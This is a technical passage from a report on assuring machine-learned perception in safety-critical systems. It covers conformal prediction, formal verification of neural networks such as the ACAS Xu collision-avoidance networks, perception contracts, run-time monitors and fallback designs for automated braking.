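5. For a new image, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 999 calibration cases and a permitted error of 1 per cent, the position is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so q is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 2.4 metres and the network estimates a distance of 30 metres, the interval runs from 27.6 to 32.4 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so braking software that uses the near end of the interval has 2.6 metres to spare instead of 5.

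The guarantee is

P(true value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

and if no two scores are equal, the probability exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). The proof is a matter of counting. Add the new case to the 999 old ones and imagine ranking all 1,000 errors. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The interval contains the true distance whenever the new error ranks 990th or lower, and the chance of that is 99 per cent.

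The argument does not depend on any property of the network. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even for a very poor model, but the intervals become wide. The choice of score also matters. In emergency braking, a distance error is dangerous only when the pedestrian is closer than the estimate, so an engineer could use f(x) − y as the score and report only a lower limit on the distance. The software would then not have to allow for harmless errors in the other direction.

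### How many cases a small error needs

If the permitted error is below 1/(n + 1), the position calculated in step 4 is beyond the end of the list. The only valid threshold is then infinite, and the interval includes every possible distance. With 999 cases, the smallest useful permitted error is one in 1,000. A permitted error of one in a million needs 999,999 cases, and q is then the largest prediction error among them. One wrong label could set this threshold and make every interval too wide to be useful.

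The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A formula in Angelopoulos and Bates gives how much the true error varies between sets. With 999 cases and a permitted error of 1 per cent, the true error lies between about 0.5 and 1.6 per cent for nine sets out of ten. With 999,999 cases and a permitted error of one in a million, the true error exceeds the permitted one in 37 per cent of sets and exceeds three in a million in 5 per cent. This last result is the 3/n rule from testing in another form, so conformal prediction does not reduce the amount of data needed.

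### An average can leave out the dangerous cases

The 99 per cent is also an average over all new cases. If wet, unlit roads make up 1 per cent of images, intervals that failed on all of those images and no others would still meet the guarantee. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful intervals for every possible input separately. But engineers can calibrate separately for each of a few groups, such as weather conditions, if each group has enough cases and the car can detect which group applies.

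Taylor and colleagues tested this with conformal risk control, a variant that limits an average loss instead of the chance of a wrong interval. Their loss is the fraction of objects in an image that the detector misses. For each weather condition, they chose the highest detection threshold τ that satisfies

(n · R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average fraction missed on n calibration images. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the new image.

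The detector was allowed to miss up to 20 per cent of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25 per cent in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate between 18.8 and 19.4 per cent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, with a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Separate night thresholds met the limit but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, far too many for emergency braking. Lowering the threshold further would not have helped much, because the detector never found 11 to 18 per cent of objects at any threshold.

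### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The counting argument is valid only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the data. Independent cases from the same conditions are exchangeable, but calibration images from summer and new images from winter are not, nor are consecutive images from one video. Several methods relax this requirement, but each has a drawback.

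If only the mix of conditions changes and engineers know the new mix, they can weight the calibration cases to match it, and the guarantee still holds. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) allows weights chosen in advance, for example to favour recent cases, without knowledge of the change. The guaranteed coverage then falls by an amount that depends on how different the cases are, which usually cannot be calculated. Weighting can still work well without a known bound. Taylor and colleagues cite a test of a similar method on artificial series with abrupt changes, in which weighting cut the miss rate from 24.6 to 19.6 per cent, against a permitted 20 per cent.

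For cases that depend on one another, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) keeps the ordinary procedure but subtracts penalties from its guarantee. If the penalties add up to 2 percentage points, intervals designed for 99 per cent coverage are guaranteed only 97 per cent. That loss may be acceptable for a weather forecast, but it is far larger than a permitted error of one in a million.

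Adaptive methods adjust the permitted error after each prediction:

α_next = α_now + γ · (α − e)

where e is 1 if the last interval was wrong and 0 if it was right. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, one wrong interval roughly halves the permitted error, which widens the next interval, and it takes 99 correct ones to undo the change. Over a long run, the share of wrong intervals approaches α however the data change. But the guarantee no longer covers the next prediction, and many errors can occur together when fog first comes in. The system must also learn the true answer soon afterwards. A battery controller can do so when the cell is full or empty, while a car may never find out about a pedestrian it missed.

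Even a valid bound for each image does not give a bound for a whole encounter. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) treats the step from component guarantees to system guarantees as an open research problem.

### Railway signals, runways and everyday objects

In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) enlarged the boxes around railway signals so that each box would contain the whole signal. They used 3,414 images from videos of 41 French lines. Zouzou and colleagues did the same for runways, because a landing system that crops out part of the runway may lose the corners it uses to calculate the aircraft's position.

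| Task | Permitted error | Measured error | Enlargement of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signals, counting only detected ones | 10% | 0–8% | 1.3–2.0 times |
| Railway signals, counting missed ones too | 10% | 9–12% | 2.5–13.9 times |
| Runways | 30% | 23–26% | 1.11–1.16 times |

The results in the two railway rows depend heavily on what the guarantee covers. The first guarantee applies only to signals the detector has found, so a detector can do well by finding few signals and placing them accurately. One version of the YOLOv5 network needed the smallest margins under this guarantee but the largest under the second, which also counts missed signals. Two of the five detectors could not meet the second guarantee because adding a margin to predicted boxes cannot make up for signals that have no box.

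The runway boxes needed margins of only 7 to 12 pixels a side on average. The measured error rate was below the permitted 30 per cent partly because Zouzou and colleagues divided that allowance equally among the four sides, which is cautious when errors on different sides tend to occur together. But 30 per cent is a very lenient limit for an aircraft, and each image contained only one runway.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to a detector's complete output. Its method, SeqCRC, first sets the detection threshold, so that missed objects count as errors, and then sets the box margins and the sets of possible classes. Taylor and colleagues repeated four of its experiments on photographs of everyday objects. With a permitted total error of 10 per cent, they measured errors between 8.3 and 10.0 per cent. In three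 of the four experiments, however, the average set contained between 38 and 67 of the 80 possible classes, which gives a driving system almost no information about what it has detected.

The replication also needed much smaller box margins than the original, in one case 1.3 times instead of 3.9 times. Taylor and colleagues traced the difference to a probable bug in the published code, which misplaces boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. The large margins returned when they processed eight images at a time in a smaller test. The original experiments had still kept their localisation errors just below the limit, because calibration compensates for misplaced boxes by enlarging them. Checking coverage alone would not have revealed the bug, so engineers also need to examine why an interval or box is so large.

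## Proving bounds on what the model can output

Testing and conformal prediction both rely on samples, so neither can rule out a failure on an input that nobody tried. A proof can, but only within a region of inputs that engineers have defined. For a network N, a region X and a property P, the claim to prove is

for every x in X, N(x) satisfies P

For the pedestrian detector, X might contain every image that differs from a given one by at most two brightness levels per pixel, and P might be that the pedestrian's score stays above the threshold. With five possible values for each of a million pixels, X contains 5 to the power of a million images, too many to run one by one. A program called a verifier therefore analyzes whole ranges of inputs at once. It proves that P is true for every input in X, finds a counterexample (an input in X for which P is false), or runs out of time.

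### Passing ranges through a network

The simplest method is interval propagation, which computes the lowest and highest value each neuron can have. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. If the network adds the two outputs, interval propagation gives a range of 0 to 2, which is correct. If it subtracts one from the other, the method gives

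lowest value: 0 − 1 = −1
highest value: 1 − 0 = 1

The true output is always 0, because both neurons receive the same x. Interval propagation ignores this link and combines the highest value of one neuron with the lowest value of the other, although these two values can never occur together. The bounds are valid but too wide to prove, for example, that the output stays below 0.5. In a deep network, this excess width usually grows from layer to layer.

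Linear relaxation preserves the link by enclosing each neuron's output between straight lines that depend on x. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so the difference is x − x = 0. If x can range from −1 to 1, ReLU has a bend at zero, and the lines no longer fit exactly:

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2

The difference between the neurons then lies between −1/2 and 1/2, while interval propagation gives −1 to 1. Other lower lines are valid, and verifiers adjust their slopes to get the tightest bounds.

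Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. For x between −1 and 0, both neurons output 0, and for x between 0 and 1, both output x. The difference is 0 in each case, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the verifier picks a neuron whose input could be negative or positive and computes new bounds for each case. It discards the cases where the bounds prove the property and splits the others again.

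With n undecided neurons, there can be 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle with many yes-or-no variables, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. Most practical networks are easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons tightened the bounds enough to decide all the rest.

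### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of its own aircraft and an intruder to choose one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Its designers calculated a score for each advisory in advance and stored the scores in a table. Even a version with about 180 times fewer entries takes more than 2 gigabytes, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory of a current flight computer as 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each to imitate the table. Together, the networks take less than 3 megabytes.

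*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that such networks performed as well as the lookup table in simulation. Simulations cover only a finite number of encounters, so Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties of an early prototype. The accompanying table lists seven of these properties.

| Situation | Required output | Result |
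|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
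| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timeout on the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the one network tested |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. Proving the first property for 41 networks took four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits. Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs decided all 186 combinations of these properties and networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each combination. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

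The ten properties do not include the absence of collisions, which depends on how the aircraft moves after each advisory and on later advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore worked backwards from collisions. They started with every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and calculated which states and advisories could have led there one second earlier. They rounded the states to a grid so they only had to run the networks on a finite number of inputs. If the search got back to a state in which the aircraft were still outside the system's range of about 10 nautical miles, it had found a route to a collision.

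Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight, and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately. Even so, they found collisions with the original networks, without any rounding. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they proved the rounded system safe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already proved simpler networks of this kind safe under stated limits on how the aircraft move, and found that looser limits could make encounters unsafe. A regulator would therefore need to check the assumptions about flight as carefully as the proof for the network.

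### Checking the network against the table

A hybrid design uses the original table as the specification, so it needs no list of properties. Christensen and colleagues describe the version introduced in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Its developers divided the inputs into boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advisories in each box agreed with the table. Where they could not prove agreement, they stored the table's entries for that box. In operation, the system uses a stored entry if there is one and otherwise runs the network. The study covered 304,000 boxes, all at one pair of speeds and with both aircraft at the same altitude. In its two best configurations, the networks agreed with the table about 95 and 96 per cent of the time.

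Christensen and colleagues replaced the proofs with a test at every point of the table. They used simplified public versions of the system, whose tables are up to 10,000 times smaller than the full system's. The best networks were correct at 97 per cent or more of the points, and a small table corrected the rest. The complete system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original for horizontal advisories and more than 10 times smaller for vertical ones. Unlike a proof about a box, which covers every input inside it, this test does not cover inputs between the points. The guarantee therefore holds in flight only if the system rounds each measurement to a point in the table before using it.

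Where a complete table exists, a network may be unnecessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead compresses the table into a graph of yes-or-no decisions, because networks only approximate the table. The graph runs in real time on small embedded computers. A pedestrian detector cannot use either approach, because no table lists the right answer for every image.

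### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The 2026 competition compared 13 verifiers on 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It decided 94 per cent of the problems in the main part of the competition. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Parameters | Permitted change to the input | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
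|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Mostly shifts in sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, small images | 68,000–76,000 | One brightness level in every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 1 to 15 levels in every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
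| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | Far fewer than YOLOv2 | Small changes to the pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One pixel value to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier proved every property of VGG-16 but left many unresolved for transformers with about 2,000 times fewer parameters. Difficulty also depends on the network's operations and on how many neurons remain undecided within the region, so a huge network can be manageable if the region is tiny.

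The detector result is the closest to the braking example, but it covers only images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property is also weak, since it requires only that at least one box still identifies the same object. No verifier proved any property for the traffic-sign networks, and every case that α,β-CROWN decided was a violation.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed program 94 times, and an unfinished newcomer 955 times. The organisers can detect a false proof if another program finds a counterexample, but may otherwise miss it. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, of which the winner could prove only 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be false. The problem set is a poor test for false proofs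 because it leaves out cases with easily found counterexamples, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Such checks will matter more as AI writes more of the verifiers. Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. It solved almost as many problems as the winner and gave no wrong answers.

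### Why small pixel changes are a weak substitute for safety

Many of these properties allow every pixel to change independently by a small amount. This is easy to define for any image, but it poorly represents the changes that occur in real driving. When a cloud moves away from the sun, thousands of pixels can brighten by 30 levels at once, far outside a region that limits each pixel's change to two levels. The same region contains vast numbers of speckled patterns that no camera would produce. A proof of robustness also shows only that the network's output stays the same within the region. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the original image, the proof may establish that it misses them in every other image in the region too.

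Training a network to make such proofs possible can make it less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify more than 95 per cent of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One of the competition's networks classified 84 per cent correctly, and its answer was provably stable under changes of two levels for 66 per cent of images. The corresponding network for changes of eight levels classified 57 per cent correctly and was provably stable for 35 per cent.

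### Properties in physical terms

A better region describes what can happen to the sensor or the scene. Brightness is a simple case. If x₀ is the original image and b is a change that affects all pixels equally, the verifier can consider

x(b) = min(x₀ + b, 255), for b between 0 and 30

The region now has one dimension instead of a million, although it contains much larger changes. The formula also includes saturation. Branch-and-bound can split the range of b into short pieces and prove a bound for each one separately.

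Sensor noise is easiest to describe when the inputs are measurements. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from a series of sensor readings. Some of the properties specified for these networks limit how much the estimate may change when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings change, or to stay within an expected range. Engineers could write similar properties for a battery, for example that a higher resting voltage at the same temperature must never lower the estimated charge.

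Camera movement is harder to verify. One set of problems in the competition uses three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how an image changes when the camera moves. The best verifiers decided 99 of its 100 cases, but the movements were tiny, with rotations of around 0.00025 degrees and shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre. The 2-degree calibration error in the earlier example is 8,000 times larger than those rotations. The problems also give the verifier only a separate range for each pixel, which loses the information that all the pixels move together, much as interval propagation does.

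Image generators can cover larger changes. In another set of problems, one network generates a camera image of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from this image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the original distance. Of 21 such properties, the best programs proved 8, found counterexamples to 12 and left 1 undecided. A similar construction for aircraft taxiing joins a generator to a steering network, and several verifiers decided all 60 of its cases.

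These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If its training data contained no wet roads, they do not apply to reflections in puddles. A counterexample may also result from an error in the generator, which can draw a vehicle at the wrong distance. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the generated images match what the camera records, and that evidence is statistical.

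### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids describing images at all. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that lists, for each true state x of the system, the estimates that the camera and network may output. For a set R of safe states, it must meet two conditions:

conformance: in every state x in R and every permitted environment, the estimate lies in M(x)
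correctness: from every state x in R, the controller's response to any estimate in M(x) keeps the system in R

In the braking example, the contract could require the model to estimate the distance from every image and never overestimate it by more than 2 metres. Suppose the car brakes fully, without delay, as soon as the estimate falls to 27.7 metres. If the car has not braked, the estimate is above 27.7 metres, so the true distance is above 25.7 metres. The car travels 0.67 metres before the next image, which leaves more than the 25 metres it needs to stop. The car therefore always stops in time, provided it was far enough away at the start.

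This proof does not depend on how the network works. It allows for any sequence of errors within the bound, including an error that lasts for the whole approach, so it does not assume that errors are independent. A missed detection breaks the contract, as does a pedestrian who first appears 20 metres ahead. A wider error bound is easier for the network to meet but makes the car brake earlier. With a bound of 10 metres, the car would have to brake when the estimated distance to a pedestrian is 35.7 metres, often for people who would have left the road in time.

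Conformance is harder to establish, because the camera, network and weather are too complex to model exactly. Miao and colleagues note that researchers have so far checked it with data. The overall safety claim can therefore be no stronger than the statistical bound from these tests, for example 3/n after n independent approaches without a breach. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reports that researchers have constructed contracts automatically from data and used them to verify several camera-based lane-keeping systems.

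Miao and colleagues also use the idea while the car is driving. The car does not know its true state, so they reverse the contract to work out which true states could have produced the current estimate. The controller then acts as if the car were in the most dangerous of these. They tested this on simulated cars following another vehicle in various kinds of weather. Of 45 scenarios that were unsafe with the original system, the correction made 33 safe, and routes took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They attribute the other 12 to failures of conformance, in which the states inferred from the estimate did not include the true one.

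### Rounding, coverage and achievable guarantees

Many verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the car's chip rounds after almost every operation. A network proven to score a pedestrian at 0.500001 or more could therefore produce a score below a threshold of 0.5 on the chip. Verifiers also make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues monitored the errors that built up in Reluplex, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct result. The competition now runs every reported counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases could still turn out differently on another implementation.

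A margin can solve this problem. If a proof shows that the score is at least 0.52, and the chip's result never differs from the exact one by more than 0.01, the score on the chip stays above 0.5. But the 0.01 limit must also hold for every input in the region, which a comparison on a few hundred images cannot establish. Converting the network to 8-bit numbers causes larger differences, so it is safer to verify the converted network directly.

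The small region that each proof covers is a more basic limit. Proofs about a thousand street images cover only those images and slight variations of them, and the next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of those regions. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a deterministic guarantee, meaning the complete absence of failures, is infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They also argued in 2023 that verifiers could not handle networks with millions of neurons. The VGG-16 results have made that objection partly outdated, but only for small regions around particular images.

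They propose a statistical guarantee instead:

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here, "error" is the probability that the component is wrong in operation, and ε and δ are small numbers. They do not expect a network to achieve this alone, because failures are too easy to find. The guarantee would apply to a network together with a monitor that rejects doubtful inputs. They estimate separately how reliable the monitor's judgements are and how many future inputs it can judge, and leave deriving a combined bound to future work.

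That conclusion is convincing for a camera on a public street, where nobody can define the set of all possible images. It is too strong for a component with a few measured inputs and a complete table of correct outputs. The hybrid version of ACAS Xu has a deterministic guarantee, but the guarantee covers only agreement with the table, not the accuracy of the measurements or the quality of the table's advice.

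## Detecting bad predictions at run time and falling back safely

Tests and proofs cover only the conditions that engineers chose to examine, so the car also needs a monitor and a fallback. The monitor watches the learned predictor while the car drives and raises an alarm when a prediction should not be trusted. The fallback is the safe behaviour the car then switches to. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that most research deals only with raising the alarm.

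### What a monitor can watch

Ferreira and colleagues separate internal monitors, which are part of the learned model, from external ones, which run beside it. A network that computes its own uncertainty along with its bounding boxes has an internal monitor. External monitors examine the model's input, internal values or output. The checks in the last two rows of the table also examine the output, but they use information that a single image does not contain.

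| What the monitor examines | A sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | Glare covers a third of the image | A clear image that the network misreads |
| Internal values | Values unlike those for training images | A mistake on an ordinary image |
| One output | A box for a person four metres tall | A person with no box |
| Outputs over time | A tracked pedestrian vanishes in mid-road | A person the detector never found |
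| Agreement with physics | A pedestrian moves three metres between two images | A wrong position that changes smoothly |

A simple monitor of internal values records the average μ and the standard deviation σ of each value over the training images. For a new image with internal values z, it computes

D = √( Σ ((z_j − μ_j) / σ_j)² )

and raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold so that 1 per cent of ordinary images exceed it. The false-alarm rate in service is then also about 1 per cent, as long as ordinary images on the road resemble the ones they used.

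Learned estimates of battery charge are especially easy to check, because the current drawn determines how much the charge should fall. Drawing 10 amperes for six minutes from a cell with a capacity of 50 ampere-hours removes 2 per cent of its charge. If the learned estimate falls by 10 per cent in that time, either the estimate or the current sensor is wrong, but the check cannot identify which. It also cannot detect slow drift in the estimate, such as a tenth of a per cent every six minutes.

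The right response depends on the cause of the problem. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor can help when the first one fails, but not when a detector trained on summer data has to detect people in winter clothes. If a dog crosses the road and the network has no class for dogs, it cannot classify the dog correctly, so the fallback must not depend on getting a better prediction. The car cannot choose between these responses if the alarm indicates only that something is wrong. Deliberate attacks, such as black lines painted on the road to imitate lane markings, are likely to fool general-purpose monitors as well as the network.

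### A rule about flickering pedestrians

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present FAME, a framework for building monitors that check outputs over time. Engineers write a safety rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change, and a program translates the rule into code that runs beside the detector. One of their examples is

G( (distance < 30 and pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1] (score > 0.8) )

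G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some moment in the next 0.1 seconds". The score must therefore exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever the detector reports a pedestrian within 30 metres. The monitor works without access to the network's weights, but it can detect a violation only after the 0.1 seconds have passed, and by then the car in the braking example has moved two metres.

Yang and Wang tested a related rule in a simulator, requiring the score for any pedestrian within 30 metres to stay above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images. The monitor stores recent results and counts the bad ones. If it stores results for 20 images, the third bad one breaches the rule. The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent as much processor time as the detector.

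In 100 simulated drives with clear visibility, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these. In one of them, a mailbox hid up to 40 per cent of a pedestrian, and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images. In another, the car turned a corner into low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 images. The monitor raised an alarm because a person close to the car had vanished without leaving the monitored area.

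The detection rate of 94 per cent overstates the monitor's performance, because Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks. The rate is also based on only 31 failures, so the true rate could be as low as 79 per cent. In the two drives that the monitor missed, the detector had classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. The rule covers only objects classified as pedestrians, so it also misses any pedestrian whom the detector never reports. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has the positions of the real pedestrians, but a car would need another source for that information.

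The framework is described as enforcing "provable safety". A proof could show at most that the monitor evaluates its rule correctly, and a detector can obey that rule and still miss a person.

Consistency rules could still have helped in the Tempe crash. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites the crash to argue that perception metrics should account for inconsistent classifications. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the software had reclassified the pedestrian twice in about a second. A monitor that allowed only one change in two seconds would have raised an alarm when the car was more than 80 metres away and could still stop easily. However, this rule is chosen in hindsight, and it might also trigger many times an hour for distant objects that are hard to classify and pose no danger.

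### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much research on monitors concerns unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs. Researchers reason that a network has learned nothing reliable about images unlike its training data, so the car should not trust its predictions for them. Ferreira and colleagues object that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. They also consider "unfamiliar" ambiguous, since every new image differs from the training images in some way.

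Results from earlier sections support both halves of the objection. Pedestrian detectors did worse on people with straight arms, even though that pose was more common in the data, so a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to reject those images. Conversely, a traffic-sign system correctly classified 37 per cent of unfamiliar-looking signs.

Suppose, with otherwise invented figures, that 100 signs in 10,000 look unfamiliar, and that the system misclassifies 63 of them and 1 per cent of the 9,900 familiar signs. Even a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar sign would catch only 63 of the 162 mistakes, because the other 99 are on familiar signs. It would also reject 37 correct answers. Unfamiliarity is still a useful warning, because the error rate is 63 times as high on unfamiliar signs as on familiar ones.

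Defenders of these monitors can also reply that their purpose is to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than mistakes. A safety case rests on tests in certain conditions, so it provides no evidence for an answer given outside those conditions, even if the answer is right. The analysis in the stop-sign example assumed that the recogniser always fails outside its operational domain, in which case the car should reject every answer it gives there. A monitor of unfamiliar inputs also needs no examples of mistakes to learn from, which is useful for conditions that nobody has recorded yet.

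This reply justifies using such a monitor to enforce the operational domain, but the monitor's success at recognising unfamiliar images does not measure how many mistakes it catches. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions, but still testing each cause of error separately, because a monitor that reliably detects sensor noise may be poor at detecting winter clothes.

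### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one image in 10,000 is degraded enough to make the detector unreliable. A monitor detects 95 per cent of the degraded images and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the good ones. In a million images, it produces

real alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9 per cent, are real. At 30 images a second, the car would have about 1,080 false alarms an hour. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add only five real alarms per million images. Most alarms are false because bad images are rare, so the share of real alarms rises in conditions where bad images are more common. If half the images in thick fog are degraded, 99 per cent of the same monitor's alarms there are real.

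Combining images helps if real problems persist across consecutive images and false alarms do not. Suppose degraded images come in episodes of 30, each lasting one second, and the car responds only after three alarms in a row. The table covers 10 million images, or about 93 hours of driving, with 33 such episodes. The first row shows the number of alarms on single images, and the other two show the number of runs of at least three alarms.

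| Alarm rule | False alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 100,000 | 950 | 0.9% |
| Three in a row, false alarms independent | 10 | 33 | 77% |
| Three in a row, 90% of false alarms followed by another | 8,100 | 33 | 0.4% |

Waiting for three images makes most responses justified if false alarms are independent, but most of that benefit disappears if they cluster, for example because a harmless pattern of shadows stays in view. Engineers therefore have to measure how long false alarms last as well as how common they are. Waiting for the third image also takes 67 milliseconds, during which the car travels 1.3 metres.

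With the single-image rule, the car would fall back needlessly about 105 times for each useful fallback. That rate could be acceptable if the fallback is washing the windscreen, but not if it is braking hard in front of a lorry. Yang and Wang warn that needless interventions create new hazards and erode trust in the system. A car can therefore respond in stages, increasing its following distance after a weak alarm and braking only after a strong or persistent one.

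Some needless interventions are not serious. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a preliminary investigation, begun in 2022, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. That conclusion applies to the braking those cars did, so it would not justify a monitor that often ordered emergency stops.

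### Withholding an answer

A classifier with a reject option may answer "don't know". If a wrong answer costs w, withholding an answer costs c, and the probability that the answer is wrong is q, then answering costs q·w on average. The classifier should therefore answer only if

q < c / w

If a hospital judges a wrong result from a program that reads scans to be 200 times as bad as having to ask a radiologist to look, the program should withhold its answer whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.5 per cent.

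Two figures describe a program that can decline to answer: the share of cases it answers and its error rate on those cases. If it answers 8,000 of 10,000 scans and gets 16 wrong, its error rate is 0.2 per cent, and radiologists still have 2,000 scans to read. The error rate alone is a poor basis for comparing products, because a program that answered nothing would make no mistakes.

Ferreira and colleagues describe rejection as a typical defence against objects outside a network's classes. It works less well for a pedestrian detector. The rule needs a trustworthy value of q, and even calibrated scores may not provide one in fog or darkness. It also cannot apply to a pedestrian for whom the detector has drawn no box. Finally, the car may have only a quarter of a second to respond, so it may not be able to hand the decision to a person, as the hospital can with a radiologist.

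### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers use a complex controller without fully verifying it. A simple controller, which they can verify by established methods, serves as a backup. A switch leaves the complex controller in charge only while the simple one could still take over and keep the system safe. Run-time assurance is the general name for this approach.

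In a car approaching a stationary pedestrian, the simple controller could just brake. Let d be the distance to the pedestrian, v the speed, a the deceleration, Δ the time until the next decision and t the time the brakes take to build up pressure. The complex controller may continue if

d − v · (Δ + t) ≥ v² / (2a)

provided that it cannot speed the car up in the meantime. The left side is the distance that would remain if the switch waited for one more image before braking, and the right side is the stopping distance. At 20 metres a second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, 33 milliseconds between decisions and 100 milliseconds of pressure build-up, the switch must order braking before d falls below 27.7 metres. However badly the complex controller drives, the condition still protects the pedestrian.

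But the switch needs a value for d. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions and often assume that its perception of the surroundings is correct. If d comes from the camera and the detector misses the pedestrian, the switch will calculate that the road is clear.

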